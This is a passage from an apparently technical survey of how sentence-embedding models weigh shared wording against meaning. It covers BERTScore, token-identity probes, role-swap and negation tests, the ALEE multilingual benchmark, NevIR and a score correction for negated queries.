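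Shared words also affected systems that compare texts without a sentence embedding. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues asked a language model to write a false summary that used as many of the article's words as possible but was about something else. BERTScore, which compares contextual token vectors, rated the false summary at least as highly as the genuine one in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model gives to the text, did so in 20%. The false summaries were deliberately extreme, so ordinary bad summaries should cause fewer errors.

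In another experiment, they edited 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and tested it on prompts about other facts. The most probable next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of prompts worded differently, so shared wording raised the rate of unwanted changes by only 7.3 percentage points.

### Why unreadable words can still raise similarity

The token-identity probe that Rizwan and colleagues ran at each layer takes the vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ at a token's position, applies a learned matrix and offset, and compares the result with the vector $\mathbf{e}_v$ that the model's input table holds for each vocabulary item $v$:

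$$\text{score}(v) = \cos(A\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{c},\ \mathbf{e}_v)$$

Each layer has its own $A$ and $\mathbf{c}$, trained on Wikipedia text.

The middle layers, where this probe did worst, also had the most triplet errors. Errors were less common in later layers, where token identity was partly readable again. If readability measured how strongly words influence similarity, the middle layers should have had the fewest errors.

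An encoder can do badly on the probe and still give the anchor and the distractor similar embeddings, because the two results depend on different comparisons. The probe fails when no single set of weights detects "motorcycle" in every context, as may have happened with the autoencoder. But the anchor and the distractor have "motorcycle" in the same position with almost the same neighbours, so the layer produces almost the same vector in both, and their pooled embeddings will be close however badly the probe does. The paraphrase has the word in a different position and context, so sharing it does less to bring the paraphrase's embedding close to the anchor's.

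Triplet errors also depend on how strongly the embedding represents meaning. Suppose the cosine between the anchor and another sentence $x$ is roughly

$$\cos(a, x) \approx \alpha\, o(a,x) + \beta\, m(a,x) + \gamma$$

where $o$ is word overlap, $m$ is 1 if the meanings match and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the same for both candidates. In the motorcycle example, the distractor has 0.42 more overlap, so it wins whenever $0.42\alpha > \beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the paraphrase wins. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 0.1, the distractor wins, although words now affect the cosine less than before. Something like this may happen in the middle layers, where scores on several kinds of MTEB task also dip or level off.

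The measurements do not show which explanation is right. The probe reads individual token vectors, while the triplet test uses pooled ones, and Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not establish a causal mechanism. Still, because the two results diverge, a layer's token-identity score cannot measure how much its similarities depend on shared words.

### More recent tests of roles and negation

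Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, repeated the role test with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter language model, the role-swapped "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer". They had standardised every coordinate first, so a few dominant coordinates cannot explain the result. By contrast, 117 people rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the role-swapped sentence. None of the four models had been trained on sentence similarity.

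Denning and colleagues then tested for role information by training a linear classifier on the difference between two sentences' vectors to predict whether the sentences had the same roles. They found little evidence of role information in the vectors, but this test could miss it. If a coordinate is +1 for one assignment of roles and −1 for the other, the difference is 0 when the roles match and +2 or −2 when they don't. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so a linear classifier can succeed only if the order of the sentences within pairs provides extra information. In BERT, some attention heads (the components that control how tokens combine information) did distinguish the roles, so the model computes them even if they barely affect the similarity of its vectors.

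In *A Comparative Study of Sentence Embedding Models’ Sensitivity*, Karimi, Pirgazi and colleagues tested eight encoders that had been trained on pairs of texts. They trained a small classifier on frozen embeddings to detect paraphrases in PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The best encoder, a paraphrase model based on MPNet, reached 65.1%, compared with 89.4% on ordinary Quora question pairs. Sinha and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa showed that the PAWS task is quite solvable.

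Karimi and colleagues tested encoders on triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor. In three encoders, including LaBSE, the cosines for paraphrases and distractors largely overlapped. The search models E5, GTE and BGE gave paraphrases slightly higher cosines than distractors on average. Karimi and colleagues interpret this small gap as weak discrimination, but only a triplet success rate could show how often a distractor scored higher than the paraphrase.

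For negation, *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) measures the cosine similarity of negated and lightly altered sentences to their originals, and how much the two distributions overlap. An overlap of 0 means the distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The overlap ranged from 0.02 in one case to 0.98 for an MPNet-based SBERT model on another dataset. With fastText, negated sentences were closer to the originals than the lightly altered ones were.

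### Removing the distractor's advantage

In most of these tests, the distractor shares more words with the anchor than the paraphrase does. A failure therefore shows that wording outweighed meaning, but the embedding may still register the change in meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates the effects of wording and meaning by using four variants of each anchor. Two agree with the anchor and two oppose it, and in each pair, one variant is worded like the anchor and the other is worded differently.

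Some encoders clearly register reversals of meaning, but differences in word overlap can hide this completely. When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded paraphrases, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, so every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase. With overlap balanced, the AUCs for the same encoders ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on complete reversals and paraphrases that both shared about 72% of their words with the anchor. There were only ten pairs of each kind per task, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.

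*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) removes the advantage of shared words by using an anchor in a different language. For example, the anchor might be a Romansh sentence meaning "The doctor believes the treatment works", which the encoder has to place closer to that English sentence than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The anchor shares few words with either English sentence, so matching words helps little.

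They produced the altered English sentences automatically, by converting each original into a graph of who does what, changing one element and turning the graph back into text. The four changes were adding a negation, swapping roles, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a broader one, such as "bird" for "penguin". The table gives the share of triplets that each encoder got right, averaged over these changes and all the languages in each collection, where guessing would give 0.5.

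| Encoder | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.801 |
| GTE multilingual base | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.680 | 0.752 |
| Granite multilingual, 107M | 0.716 | 0.759 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.696 | 0.735 | 0.644 | 0.691 |

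Negation was the easiest change in all three collections, while role swaps, opposites and broader words were harder and about equally difficult. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher than smaller ones, but even the largest scored lower than LaBSE, which has far fewer parameters. LaBSE was trained to match translations using hard negatives, which is almost exactly what this test requires. Its poor results in Karimi and colleagues' English tests show how much an encoder's rank depends on the test's format.

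In the 61-language collection, scores fell by an average of 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence changed. This drop would be expected if the altered sentence contributes only a small part of the paragraph's embedding.

Poor coverage of rare languages lowers some of these scores, and the way the altered sentences were made may raise them. In the 200-language collection, the median original has 24 tokens and the median altered sentence 20, so the conversion probably drops some details. An encoder could then choose the original because it is more complete. In manual checks of 200 pairs per collection, nearly all the altered sentences differed in meaning as intended.

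### Is high similarity wrong for opposite sentences?

"The dog bit the man" and "the dog did not bite the man" are about the same dog, man and alleged event. One could argue that they should therefore have a high cosine similarity, and Zhu and colleagues say they expect this of a sentence and its negation. Their test requires only that the paraphrase score higher than the negation.

For many searches, even that requirement is unnecessary. Someone who wants to know whether a drug causes headaches needs both the studies that found headaches and the studies that found none. The requirement is also unnecessary for grouping documents by subject. An encoder that fails triplet tests may work well for these uses.

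The argument does not cover uses where a high similarity score is taken to mean that two texts agree. Frias lists removing duplicates, reusing a stored answer for a new question, and grading answers against a correct one. Frias found that fixed cosine cut-offs for such uses often accept reversals. The argument also fails for STS-style tests if the aim is to match human judgements, because Denning and colleagues' participants rated role-swapped sentences as much less similar to the originals than passive versions were.

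Some searches depend on negation too. Each test in NevIR, a retrieval benchmark, has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one right for each query. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random ranking does 25% of the time. An encoder that ignored the negation would score zero, because it would rank the documents the same way for both queries and get one wrong. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that all-mpnet-base-v2 scores 8.1%, so it usually gives both queries the same ranking.

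Contrastive training on 248,000 triplets, with negated sentences as hard negatives, raised this to 40.6%. Accuracy on queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's films except a named one, rose from 69.3% to 73.1% (guessing gives 50%). But the average score on MTEB's ordinary retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, so making an encoder more sensitive to negation can make it worse at finding documents on the right subject.

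*NSFL* (2026) avoids retraining by changing how the search system calculates its scores. If $q^+$ is a query, $q^-$ its negated version and $S$ the encoder's similarity score, the new score for a document $d$ is

$$S'(q^-, d) = 2S(q^-, d) - S(q^+, d) = S(q^-, d) + \big[S(q^-, d) - S(q^+, d)\big]$$

The words that the two queries share contribute about equally to both scores, so they largely cancel in the bracket, leaving mostly the effect of the negation, which the formula counts twice. The correction raised the NevIR score by 19% to 25%, so the original embeddings already contained a usable negation signal, but it was too weak to determine the ranking. To use the correction, a search system has to recognise negated queries and also embed an affirmative version of each.
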